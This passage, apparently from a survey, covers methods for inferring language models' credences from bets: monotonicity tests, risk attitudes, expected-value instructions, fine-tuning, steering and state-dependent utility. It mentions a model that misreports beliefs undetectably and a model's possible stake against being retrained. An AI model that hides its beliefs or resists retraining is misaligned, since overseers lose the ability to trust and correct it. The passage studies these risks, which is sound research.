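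Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best stake than if they had never bet. This measure combines stakes that were too small with bets on the wrong side, so the direction of the bets is more informative. Each model bet on the side its confidence favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Difficulty with the task probably doesn't explain this for most models, since all but Gemma 2 9B always chose the favorable side in a practice round with a fair coin priced at 0.25 or 0.75.

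These results show that the reports predict the bets poorly, but the models may still have bet in line with what they believed at the time. The betting prompt told each model to form its own estimate and compare it with the price, which the earlier prompt had not shown. A model that first reported 55% might now estimate 40% and, at a price of 0.45, sensibly bet on No. Deferring partly to the market would not explain this reversal, because an estimate that moves only part of the way toward the price stays on the same side of it. A new estimate could cross the price, though, especially if the first one was close to it. Pal and colleagues found that each model chose much the same sides under both utility functions, so the bets were not random. A researcher could check whether the estimate had changed by asking for it again in the betting prompt. It would also help to group wrong-side bets by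 the distance between report and price, because a new estimate is less likely to cross a gap of 30 points than one of 3.

Pal and colleagues' other two experiments come closer to testing monotonicity. In one, a model could look up an answer if it was unsure. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. Pal and colleagues checked only whether the model skipped the search or stood by its answer more often as its confidence rose, without assuming how confident it should be before doing so. They used a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfectly steady rise. For standing by an answer, the average correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better calibration was only weakly related to consistency across the three experiments.

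Actions can also shift during reasoning while reports stay much the same. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents changed their preferred action 682 times, but at least one of their six reports about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. This measure is coarse, since a belief can move from 60% to 80% without changing whether it is right.

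### When the report is a risk score

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses reports and actions to measure risk attitude itself. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone in an unseen wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among three assets. In each task they gave a risk score from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which Sun and colleagues placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers then fitted a curve predicting the decision from the score and used the curve's average height as their measure of risk attitude.

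Every model became more cautious as its score rose, which monotonicity requires. In the drone task, the models ranked from most to least cautious were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. In the other two tasks, Grok 4 was the most cautious, and the other five kept the same order.

Sun and colleagues left Grok 4 out of their main stability test after seeing the results, but the agreement among the other five models is still unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance of finding a model whose removal would leave the other five in the same order on all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400.

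It is less clear that the stable trait is an attitude to risk. The prompts asked how dangerous the environment was or how turbulent the market was, not how likely a particular event was. A danger score can include how bad the harm would be and how much risk the model will tolerate. If a cautious model gives higher scores for the same chance of a crash, the scores already include some of its caution, and its decisions will look bolder than they are when compared with those scores.

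Differences in how models use the scale could also produce a stable ranking. Two models might both turn cautious when the chance of harm reaches 20%, but one might rate that danger at 20 and the other at 40. The second would then appear to tolerate twice as much risk. If it gives higher ratings in every task, it will always look more aggressive.

The timing of the scores adds to the problem. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the flight, when the prompt listed the drone's collisions and remaining battery, so a reckless flight could raise the score. In the portfolio task, the model gave the score and the allocation in the same reply, so it could make one fit the other. It would be better to ask the model before the decision, in a separate context, for the probability of a defined event, such as the drone hitting a wall on a given route.

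Asking a model for a probability may not remove its attitudes from the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The part of confidence unrelated to the probabilities of the answer tokens still predicted the decision, but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. However, a sincere but mistaken belief would produce the same pattern, because it would guide the model's actions without tracking the truth.

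### Why passing does not establish a credence

A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions carry no information. It also doesn't violate monotonicity, since its action frequency stays flat as the report rises. A researcher therefore has to require that the frequency rises with the report.

Even then, the tests cannot confirm that the reported numbers are the model's credences. Suppose a model acts on credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 but reports their squares, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Sufficiency depends only on which cases share a report, and when there are two possible states, monotonicity depends only on the order of the reports. Squaring changes neither, so the false reports pass whenever the true credences would. A model that reported 1 minus its credence would also pass, because a researcher who assumes nothing about utility can't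 rule out an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses. If the researcher assumed that the model prefers correct diagnoses, the tests would detect the reversal but not the squaring.

More analysis of the same data would not help. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some agent in a slightly broader class could believe the reported probabilities and produce exactly the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. They add that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs without being detected by the tests. To find out whether a report of 0.64 reflects a credence of 0.8, the researcher has to compare the event with a known chance, for example by measuring its matching probability.

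## Instructing or training a model to maximize expected value

The methods so far either estimate a model's existing risk attitude or are designed so that it doesn't affect the result. A researcher can also try to set the risk attitude, by telling or training the model to maximize its expected winnings. If this works, the researcher can read the model's credence directly from the odds at which it starts to accept a bet.

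### Reading a credence from the switching odds

A suitable instruction might read: "Choose the option that gives you more points on average. Use your own estimate of how likely the event is, and give no extra weight to certainty or to avoiding losses." The researcher then offers a bet that loses 100 points if event E does not happen and wins G points if it does, and varies G from prompt to prompt. A model that follows the instruction and has credence p accepts when

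p·G > (1 − p)·100, or equivalently p > 100/(100 + G).

Suppose the model declines at 180 points and accepts at 220. These two answers imply a credence between 0.31 and 0.36. If we estimate the switching point at about 200, the odds are 2 to 1 against the event, and the credence is about one third (100/300).

This reading assumes that the model follows the instruction, and that neither the instruction nor the payoffs change its belief. The first assumption failed badly in *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, a blog post by kosti. The prompt described several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, as perfectly rational gamblers whose only aim was to maximize expected winnings. The models chose between a bet that paid 50 if a 1,024-sided die landed on a prime and one that paid a varying amount if it didn't. Since 172 of the numbers are prime, the chance of a prime is 0.168, so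 a model following the instruction should switch to the second bet when it pays about 10.

The prompt also told the models to answer without reasoning. Sonnet 4 kept choosing the second bet until it paid only about 0.005 against 50, which implies that the chance of a prime was about 0.0001. Yet when kosti asked for the probability directly, again without reasoning, all the models came close to the right answer. Sonnet 4 seems to have picked the more likely event and mostly ignored the payouts.

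### Checks to run first

Bets with known chances, offered under the same instruction, would have exposed this problem. The table lists checks suited to a credence near one third. In each, the event is that a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. As in earlier designs, the prompt should list the balls rather than state the percentage.

| What the check covers | Offer | What an expected-value maximizer does |
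|---|---|---|
| Gains only | A sure 30 points, or 100 points if the ball is red | Takes the sure amount with 27 red balls and the bet with 33 |
| Gains and losses | Win 200 points if the ball is red, otherwise lose 100 | Declines with 30 red balls and accepts with 36 |
| Stake size | Win 2 million points or lose 1 million | The same |
| Wording | Pay 100 points for insurance against losing 300 if the ball is red | Declines with 30 red balls and buys with 36 |

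An agent with linear value and a loss-aversion multiplier of 1.5 passes the first check but fails the second, because it accepts that bet only when at least 43 balls are red. Large stakes need their own check because even GPT-5.6 grew more cautious when millions of dollars were at stake.

The insurance offer helps separate caution from a mistaken belief. The insurance and the bet both have a risk-neutral threshold of one third. An agent with logarithmic utility and 1,000 points in total buys the insurance once its credence is above 0.30, but accepts the bet only above 0.37. Its caution therefore makes the event look more likely when it is offered the insurance and less likely when it is offered the bet. Loss aversion with linear value raises only the threshold for the bet. A model that overestimates the chance of a red ball is too ready both to buy the insurance and to accept the bet.

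A finer test uses gambles with expected values slightly below and slightly above a sure amount. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes items with the stated goal "Maximise expected value" that offer a 50% chance of $199 or a 50% chance of $201, with expected values of $99.50 and $100.50. If an agent with a power utility function prefers a sure $100 to the first gamble but prefers the second gamble to a sure $100, its σ must be between 0.993 and 1.007.

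The number of wordings a researcher needs to test depends on the model. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their gamble for 20 tokens in 37 ways, and wrote another 31 versions that added a sentence that should not matter, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer. Even after they excluded the most extreme fifth of the results, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens in each set. For GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it varied by at most 0.004 tokens. These prompts did not ask the models to maximize expected value, so the results show how stable each model is without that instruction.

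### How well instructions work

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested a related instruction on twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. One version of their prompt began by telling the model to answer as a "rational investor" who follows expected utility theory. They asked each model six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, roughly 100 times each. Most of the questions came from classic psychology experiments.

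The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions. Both effects were small, and the second was only weakly significant. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points on three questions about gambles.

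These results are limited evidence of risk neutrality because the instruction referred to expected utility rather than expected value. A risk-averse agent can maximize expected utility, and Bini and colleagues counted it as rational to take a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000. Their four-step procedure specified a concave utility function, so a model that followed it perfectly would be risk averse. An instruction meant to make betting odds easier to interpret should use the phrase "more points on average" and avoid the word "utility".

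The effect on belief questions is also a concern. If telling a model to act as a rational investor changes its beliefs, even slightly, its bets reflect the credence it has while playing that role. It seems safer to state the objective without assigning a role, and to ask for the probability both with and without the instruction.

Descriptions of a risk attitude are also hard to calibrate. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents given the description that the researchers kept as their "neutral" profile still had an average curvature of 0.70, where 1 is risk neutral. With that curvature, an agent that switches at odds of 2 to 1 has a credence of 0.38, rather than the 0.33 it would have if it were risk neutral. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally switched to a risky option at a reward of about 125 tokens. Describing them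 as "barely risky" had no effect, but describing them as "slightly risky" lowered the threshold to 20–25 tokens.

An example price specifies a risk attitude more precisely than an adjective such as "risk-neutral" does. To make models risk-neutral, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) told them, "You would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." The models then played games, including a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in that auction is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk, so an instruction about risk should not change the bids. But a risk-averse version of the example made the models underbid by more, and even the risk-neutral version made their play somewhat worse. Researchers could also use such a game to check whether an instruction changes more than a model's risk attitude.

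Many current models come close to maximizing expected value without being told to, so the instruction matters most for cautious models such as Opus 5 and for very large stakes. None of these studies tests the instruction in those cases.

### Twenty datasets and eight wordings

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models can turn their own beliefs into expected-value choices. It used small models, three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, none with more than 12 billion parameters. The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, covering events such as a student dropping out, a borrower defaulting or a machine failing. Each model first estimated the probability of the event five times, with no payoffs in the prompt, and the researchers used the average as its reference belief.

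In a new context, the model saw the same case with a decision to make, and gave a probability and a choice together. Five pairs of costs set the risk-neutral threshold for acting at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. Each pair appeared in eight wordings. At the 17% threshold they were:

| Wording | Offer |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600 |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for protection against a loss of 600 |
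| Bookmaker | Stake 100 to win 500 |
| Trading | Buy a contract for 100 that makes a profit of 500 |
| Contingency fee | Take a flat 100, or 600 only if the event happens |
| Holding out | Sell for 100 now, or get 600 only if the event happens |
| Ratio of losses | Missing the event costs 5 times as much as acting needlessly |
| Ratio of rewards | Acting correctly earns 5 times as much as holding correctly |

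Each model made 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt, counting both repetitions. When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just stated. A model choosing at random would contradict itself half the time.

Not all of these contradictions need be mistakes, because Yamin and colleagues judged every choice against expected value, and six of the eight wordings did not tell the model to maximize it. A model that reports 20% and declines the bookmaker's bet counts as contradicting itself, but it may just be cautious. (A model that reports exactly 50% when the costs are equal also counts as wrong if it holds, although both options are equally good.)

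A second style of prompt told the model to reason about the probability, work out the expected value of each choice and pick the better one. This cut contradictions to between 5% and 8% of cases for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The other three models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases, even when the prompt included worked examples. This style also gave the models room to calculate, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the instruction to maximize expected value.

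Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the prompts. The models had to say which cost was missing, if any. When they answered directly, they were right 11% to 43% of the time, although always saying that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. This suggests another way to check for the shortcut, which is to leave out the size of the win and see whether the model still accepts the bet. If it does, it can't be comparing the expected values of the options in the prompt.

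### Beliefs that shift when payoffs appear

The same experiment tested the assumption that payoffs leave the belief unchanged. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Yamin and colleagues first estimated how large the average difference would be from sampling noise alone. They removed it with the formula

excess shift = √(observed shift² − noise²).

If the average observed shift were 0.25 and noise alone would produce 0.15, the excess would be 0.20. The excess was 0.16 to 0.24 for direct answers and 0.10 to 0.27 for the two styles that asked for reasoning, so telling the models to calculate expected values did not reliably keep their beliefs from shifting.

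Shifts of this size can make the odds at which a model switches a poor measure of its original credence. A model whose credence is one third before it sees the payoffs switches at odds of nearly 5 to 1 if the payoffs lower that credence by 0.16, and at about even odds if they raise it by 0.16.

A shift in a model's probability estimate is harmless if, as with a market price, the estimate moves only part of the way toward the probability that the odds imply, because the model still accepts the same bets. Yamin and colleagues report the average size of the shifts but not their direction, so it is unclear how many were harmless in this way. A researcher can find out by asking for the probability at each payoff, in the same prompt as the bet and, in some runs, without the bet.

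### Training models to act on their stated beliefs

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples that paired its own reference belief with the choice that maximized expected value given that belief. Some examples contained only a short answer and others a worked calculation. The researchers held out five datasets and two of the eight wordings from each training run to test whether the models had learned the rule or only the format.

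Training on short answers reduced contradictions for every model. It worked about as well on new datasets as on those used in training, but less well on new wordings. When training included no wording with the same payoff structure, for example neither the bookmaker nor the trading version, the models' answers were still contradictory in 16% to 43% of cases.

Training on worked calculations gave the most coherent choices. The three strongest models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wordings. But with an unfamiliar payoff structure, Gemma E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse than they had before training, when the prompt simply told them to calculate.

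Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Training on short answers reduced the excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. New wordings added at most 0.02 to it, but new datasets doubled or tripled it. Before using such a model, researchers should therefore test whether it misapplies payoffs in new formats and whether its beliefs shift on new subjects.

This training makes a model's bets easier to interpret but less informative. The examples rewarded the model for repeating its reported belief and choosing accordingly. If the model had previously acted on a credence other than the one it reported, the training would have taught it to stop doing so, and its bets would no longer show the difference.

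### Training in a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster instead trained a risk attitude without supplying any beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between the logits for two portfolios matched the gap implied by a chosen value of β, their measure of risk aversion. The training also penalized position bias and sensitivity to a third option. The last column of the table illustrates the risk attitude with a portfolio that has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. It gives the lowest return the model would accept to bring the standard deviation down to 20%.

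| Version | Target β | Measured β | Lowest acceptable return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.0091 | 4.7% |
| Risk-averse target | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 7.6% |
| Nearly risk-neutral target | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | Just under 10% |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by the published standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster write that they lie inside. The misses are too small to matter in practice. The measurements came from portfolios that were not in the training data, but all the choices were single-token answers about portfolios. The original Llama had also become practically risk neutral when a compact format replaced the usual wording. A trained attitude should therefore go through the same checks as an instructed one.

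The training target doesn't have to be risk-neutral, since an observer can correct for any known utility function. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues aimed for u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars, in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), because a cautious but misaligned AI might cooperate for less money. An agent with this function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. If it is indifferent between $50 and a bet that pays $100 if event E occurs and nothing otherwise, its credence in E is (1 − e^(−0.5))/(1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.62.

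Dhoot and colleagues described this attitude in first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". All four models they tested readily followed the statements when the prompt included them. When the researchers trained the models to behave the same way without the prompt, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions on the main benchmark, but the two Qwen models improved much less.

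A model can score highly on that benchmark without having the intended utility function. In one question, the first option has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The target agent takes the first option, but so does an agent with a hundredth of its risk aversion. Gambles close to the target agent's point of indifference are a better test, and on those the trained Gemma 4 31B was too cautious every time. An observer who used the target function to infer the model's credences from its bets would therefore underestimate them.

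### Steering activations

Researchers can also change an open-weight model's internal activations while it runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying chances. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new one replaced the other, so the gambles the model preferred came up most often. They then used regression to find a direction in the model's activations that predicted these preferences. Adding that direction to the activations made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction based only on words related to risk and safety had little effect.

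Steering also seems easier to adjust than wording. Tak and colleagues found that emotional prompts changed the curvature of a model's utility function by large amounts that were hard to control, whereas steering changed it gradually as they increased the steering strength. A researcher could raise the strength until the model valued known-chance gambles at their average payoff, and then offer it bets on E.

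However, that does not always make a model risk-neutral. Zhu and colleagues' tests included a choice between an 80% chance of winning $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and the same choice with losses instead of gains. An expected-value maximizer gambles in the first case and takes the sure loss in the second. A model that avoids risk with gains but gambles to avoid losses, as many people do, would have to become more willing to take risks in the first case and less willing in the second.

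Steering may also change beliefs. Zhu and colleagues used the same method to shift the model's ratings of how risky real activities such as cheating on an exam are. These ratings may partly reflect how likely the model thinks harm is. The method worked best at a different layer for ratings than for choices, so a researcher may be able to change one without the other. The researcher should still check that the model's reported probabilities stay the same.

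A direction can carry information about risk without controlling behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered a Gemma model along a direction that distinguished realized gains and losses from unrealized ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take. Steering either way slightly raised the average wager but did not change the median.

### Does an instructed bet add anything to a report?

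The main objection to the shortcut is that the bet may only repeat the reported probability. Even without an instruction, a reasoning model may calculate its bet from the probability it would have reported, and telling it to maximize expected value makes this more likely. Agreement between the bet and the report is then weak evidence about the credence that guides the model when it isn't calculating. Forbidding the model to reason doesn't easily solve this, because the instruction to maximize expected value may then fail, as it did with Sonnet 4.

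This objection is largely right about a single bet, but a set of bets can at least test whether the model's estimate is stable. If the researcher offers the bookmaker, insurance and contingency-fee versions in separate contexts, the model has to form its estimate again each time. We would have no reason to expect a number made up for one prompt to reappear in the others, and Yamin and colleagues' small models show that an estimate can easily change once payoffs appear. The estimate is stable if all three versions imply about one third.

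A further test uses bets on events whose probability the researcher never asks for. The researcher can ask how likely E is and how likely F is if E happens, then offer bets only on both happening. If the model answers one third and one half, it should switch at odds of 5 to 1. It can still calculate that answer, but it can't repeat a number it has already given.

The spread of the answers can show whether the bets come from the same fluctuating estimates as the reports. Suppose the model reports 0.30 in half of the runs and 0.40 in the other half. If each bet relies on a fresh estimate like these, the model should accept a bet that risks 100 points to win 200 about half the time, since the bet breaks even at a credence of 0.33. If the model instead accepts that bet every time, and consistently starts accepting when the possible win reaches about 186 points, its bets reflect a steady credence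 of 0.35 and add information, because the individual reports only approximate that credence.

None of these tests would detect a model that consistently calculates from a false number. They also don't show which credence guides the model when nobody tells it to maximize anything. To learn that, the researcher has to drop the instruction and compare the switching odds with the matching probability from same-prize bets.

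## Bets on outcomes the model cares about

Most of the methods so far assume that a prize is worth as much to the agent if the event happens as if it doesn't, which can be false when the agent cares about the event. Suppose a teacher thinks there is an even chance of falling seriously ill next year. The teacher can choose between a bet that pays $1,000 in case of illness and a random draw for the same prize with k winning tickets out of 100. Money would be worth twice as much to the teacher in illness, because it could pay for treatment and help at home. The teacher therefore prefers the bet on illness until the draw has about 67 winning tickets, and an observer using the same-prize method would put the teacher's credence in illness at about 67% instead of 50%. Someone with the same credence who expected to enjoy the money less when ill might switch at 33 tickets.

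Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on how things turn out. This could also affect a language model that bets on whether its developer will retrain it. If the prize is computing time for a project the model would no longer value after retraining, its bets will understate the probability it assigns to retraining. If a model bets on whether a user will come to harm, and the winnings go to that user, its bets may overstate the probability it assigns to harm, because an injured user needs the money more.

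### What the choices reveal

Let p be the agent's credence in event E. Let D₁ be the utility that the prize adds if E happens, and D₀ the utility it adds if E doesn't happen. A bet on E adds p·D₁ to the agent's expected utility. A draw that wins the same prize with chance m, whatever happens to E, adds m·[p·D₁ + (1 − p)·D₀]. The two are equally good when

m = p·D₁ / [p·D₁ + (1 − p)·D₀], or m/(1 − m) = [p/(1 − p)] × (D₁/D₀).

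For the teacher, p is 0.5 and D₁ is twice D₀, so the matching probability m is 2/3. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives the same relation for scoring rules that pay in lottery tickets. The credence is always multiplied by the value of the prize, so a credence of 2/3 with a prize of constant value would explain the teacher's choices equally well.

The utility of the event itself cancels out. Even if a model assigned retraining a very low utility, its bets on being retrained would still reveal its credence, as long as the prize added the same utility whether or not retraining happened. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, notes that adding a constant to the utility of each state leaves the inferred belief unchanged. Requiring the prize to add the same utility either way is weaker than Ramsey's ethical neutrality, which rules out caring about the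 event at all.

In the most extreme case, the prize is worth nothing if E happens. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a political expert who believes that a candidate will win, but sees this as such a disaster that money would no longer matter. Here D₁ is zero, so the expert's matching probability for the candidate's victory is also zero, however likely the expert thinks that victory is.

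Betting on both sides does not reveal the problem. The teacher's matching probability for staying healthy is 1/3, so the two matching probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who really thought illness was twice as likely as health.

### When something already rides on the event

An agent may also have outside stakes, which are gains or losses that depend on the event but not on the bet. If illness cut the teacher's income, that would be an outside stake. Tsakas gives the example of a financial analyst who forecasts a share price while secretly owning the shares. An extra dollar may add less utility in the state where the agent is richer, as it did for the logarithmic bettor in the first section, even though the prize has the same uses in both states.

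Outside stakes therefore cause no distortion if the agent is risk neutral over its total wealth. Risk neutrality does not prevent distortion when the prize's own value depends on the outcome. The teacher could value money linearly whether sick or healthy and still have a matching probability of 2/3.

Changing the size of the prize can help tell these cases apart. In each column of the table, the agent's credence in E is 0.5, and the entries are matching probabilities for E. The second column shows the teacher's case. The third shows the logarithmic bettor, which will have 200 coins if E happens and 100 if it doesn't. The last shows Baccelli's Mr. Smith, a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, where E is the event that she survives. Mr. Smith values x dollars at x if she survives and at √x if she dies, because her death would make him more cautious.

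| Prize | Worth twice as much if E happens | Outside stakes | Worth x if E happens, √x if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

Small prizes don't remove the distortion. Mr. Smith's correct answer at a prize of 1 is a coincidence, since he would answer 0.33 at a prize of 0.25. Large prizes reduce the effect of the outside stakes because the 100 coins at issue are small by comparison, but they make Mr. Smith's answer worse. The teacher's answer is the same at every prize size, so a stable matching probability does not show that the prize has a constant value.

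Mr. Smith's preference between bets can even reverse when the prize changes. He thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can occur only if she survives than bet on her death. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death. This violates Savage's assumption that which event a person prefers to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. The economist Robert Aumann described the case in a letter to Savage, who admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

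In 1988, Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analyzed outside stakes, which an agent has when it already stands to gain or lose from the event it is betting on. Their paper was republished as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. If the agent has no outside stakes, comparing a bet with a lottery gives the right credence however curved its utility function is. Scoring rules also require that the agent have no outside stakes, and if utility is curved, they need payoffs close to zero as well. When an agent has both curved utility and outside stakes, every procedure they studied can give the wrong credence. The usual advice to keep bets small is therefore sound only if the agent has no outside stakes.

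Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, offer two ways to deal with outside stakes that the observer can't see. One assumes that utility is bounded, and its estimate approaches the true credence as the payoffs grow very large. The other infers the stakes from the agent's choices before measuring its credence. Researchers who study language models often have an easier option, because the prompt may contain the stakes. If an agent's instructions promise it 100 coins if a software release succeeds, the researcher can delete the promise or add a promise of 100 coins if the release fails. Neither change removes a stake that the model acquired in training.

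### Remedies for prizes that change in value

The simplest remedy is a prize that the model values equally whether or not the event happens. For a bet on retraining, a donation to a charity is a better prize than computing time for the model. This also works when the agent has an outside stake in the event, if it values the donation separately from its own fortune. The observer has to argue that the prize's value is constant, because bets on the event can't prove it. Placing the bet after the event is over isn't enough either. Baccelli points out that Mr. Smith's bets would be just as misleading if the operation had finished and he were still in the waiting room.

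Another approach is to ask about hypothetical situations. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) links an agent's actual preferences to those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. A prompt might tell a language model to suppose that the chance of retraining is exactly 50%. If its matching probability is then 2/3, the prize is worth twice as much to it after retraining as without it, and the researcher can halve the odds of retraining implied by its real bets. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this approach depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique credence. The correction is also right only if the model adopts the stated 50%.

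Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, require comparisons between complete outcomes, including ones in different states. For example, a football fan must say whether watching in the stadium in the rain is better than watching at home while the sun shines. They concede that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice, but some real decisions are similar. A traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather is choosing between different chances of dying. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) also allow comparisons of lotteries in different states.

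A researcher could ask a model to compare two situations, in both of which a fair coin decides whether the developer retrains it:

- If the developer retrains the model, it has a 50% chance of the prize. Otherwise it gets nothing.
- If the developer doesn't retrain the model, it gets the prize for certain. Otherwise it gets nothing.

Retraining is equally likely in both, so the model's feelings about it cancel out. If the model is indifferent, D₁/2 equals D₀, so the prize is worth twice as much after retraining. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* finds that the richer comparisons in Karni and Schmeidler's system do guarantee a unique credence. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond observable choices in a similar way.

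Tsakas's 2025 method uses ordinary bets on a second event, called a proxy. In the main example, a man is paralyzed, and his wife values money more if he recovers. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would imply a credence of 0.90 in his recovery.

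Now suppose the man joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his health is settled, his wife doesn't care which he received. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers therefore reveal an undistorted credence, and so do bets that count only if he doesn't. If these credences are 0.80 and 0.40, her overall credence r that he will recover in the trial satisfies

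0.80·r + 0.40·(1 − r) = 0.50,

so r is 0.25. Her credence that he will recover and has had the placebo is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 0.10, her credence that he would recover without the drug. The insurance choice then implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

For a bet on retraining, the proxy could be the source of a forecast. The researcher shows the model a forecast that its developer will retrain it, and says the forecast is equally likely to have come from a well-informed employee or a coin flip. Suppose bets reveal a credence of 0.60 that the employee was the source if retraining happens, and 0.40 if it doesn't. The same steps give a credence of 0.40 in retraining, excluding any evidence from the forecast itself. The method also works with outside stakes, provided they don't depend on the source. But small errors matter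 when the proxy is only loosely tied to the event. If the 0.60 were mismeasured as 0.63, the result would be 0.32 instead of 0.40.

Tsakas's 2021 test is less ambitious. It shows only whether the matching probability is too high or too low, but it needs just one more choice. The researcher finds an action that makes the event more likely, such as sending the developer a report that recommends retraining. The model then chooses between two coin flips:

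| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Prize and report | Neither |
| Apart | Prize only | Report only |

The report goes out half the time in both cases, so the choice can't affect whether retraining happens. A model that prefers "together" values the prize more if the developer retrains it, so its matching probability for retraining is too high. The advantage of "together" is half the increase in probability times (D₁ − D₀). If the report raises the chance of retraining by 10 percentage points and D₁ is twice D₀, the advantage is only 0.05·D₀, which noise in the model's choices could easily hide. Tsakas also warns that the agent must not care about the action itself. For example, to test a bet on harm to a user, the researcher should not propose an action that endangers the user.

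### Whether models have such stakes

*Utility Engineering* provides evidence that models have consistent preferences over outcomes. Its researchers, led by Mantas Mazeika, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They presented the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome using

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

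where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also showed more aversion to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, including GPT-4o.

This is some reason to think a model could care about retraining, but it doesn't show that the model's bets on retraining would mislead. A dislike of retraining cancels out when bets are compared, and the study did not measure whether a prize was worth more in one state than the other. Its method could measure this using four outcomes: retraining or no retraining, each with and without the prize. If the prize added 0.8 units of utility in one state and 0.4 in the other, the ratio would be 2. That ratio would depend on the assumed form of the noise, because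 a ranking alone doesn't determine the size of the gaps in utility.

The study's most striking numbers are sensitive in a similar way. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers fitted the curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b, divided by a. Halving the slope would therefore turn a rate of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. The prompt also forced a choice between A and B, so a model could not say that it valued the lives equally. (Averaging over the two orders can still reveal indifference.)

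Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 became more cautious when its tokens affected an AI's processor cores or steering, but those consequences were attached to the prize, not to the event being bet on. So there seems to be little evidence that state-dependent utility distorts models' bets. The possibility is still worth testing when a bet concerns the model's own future or harm to people.

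### Refusing to bet on a death

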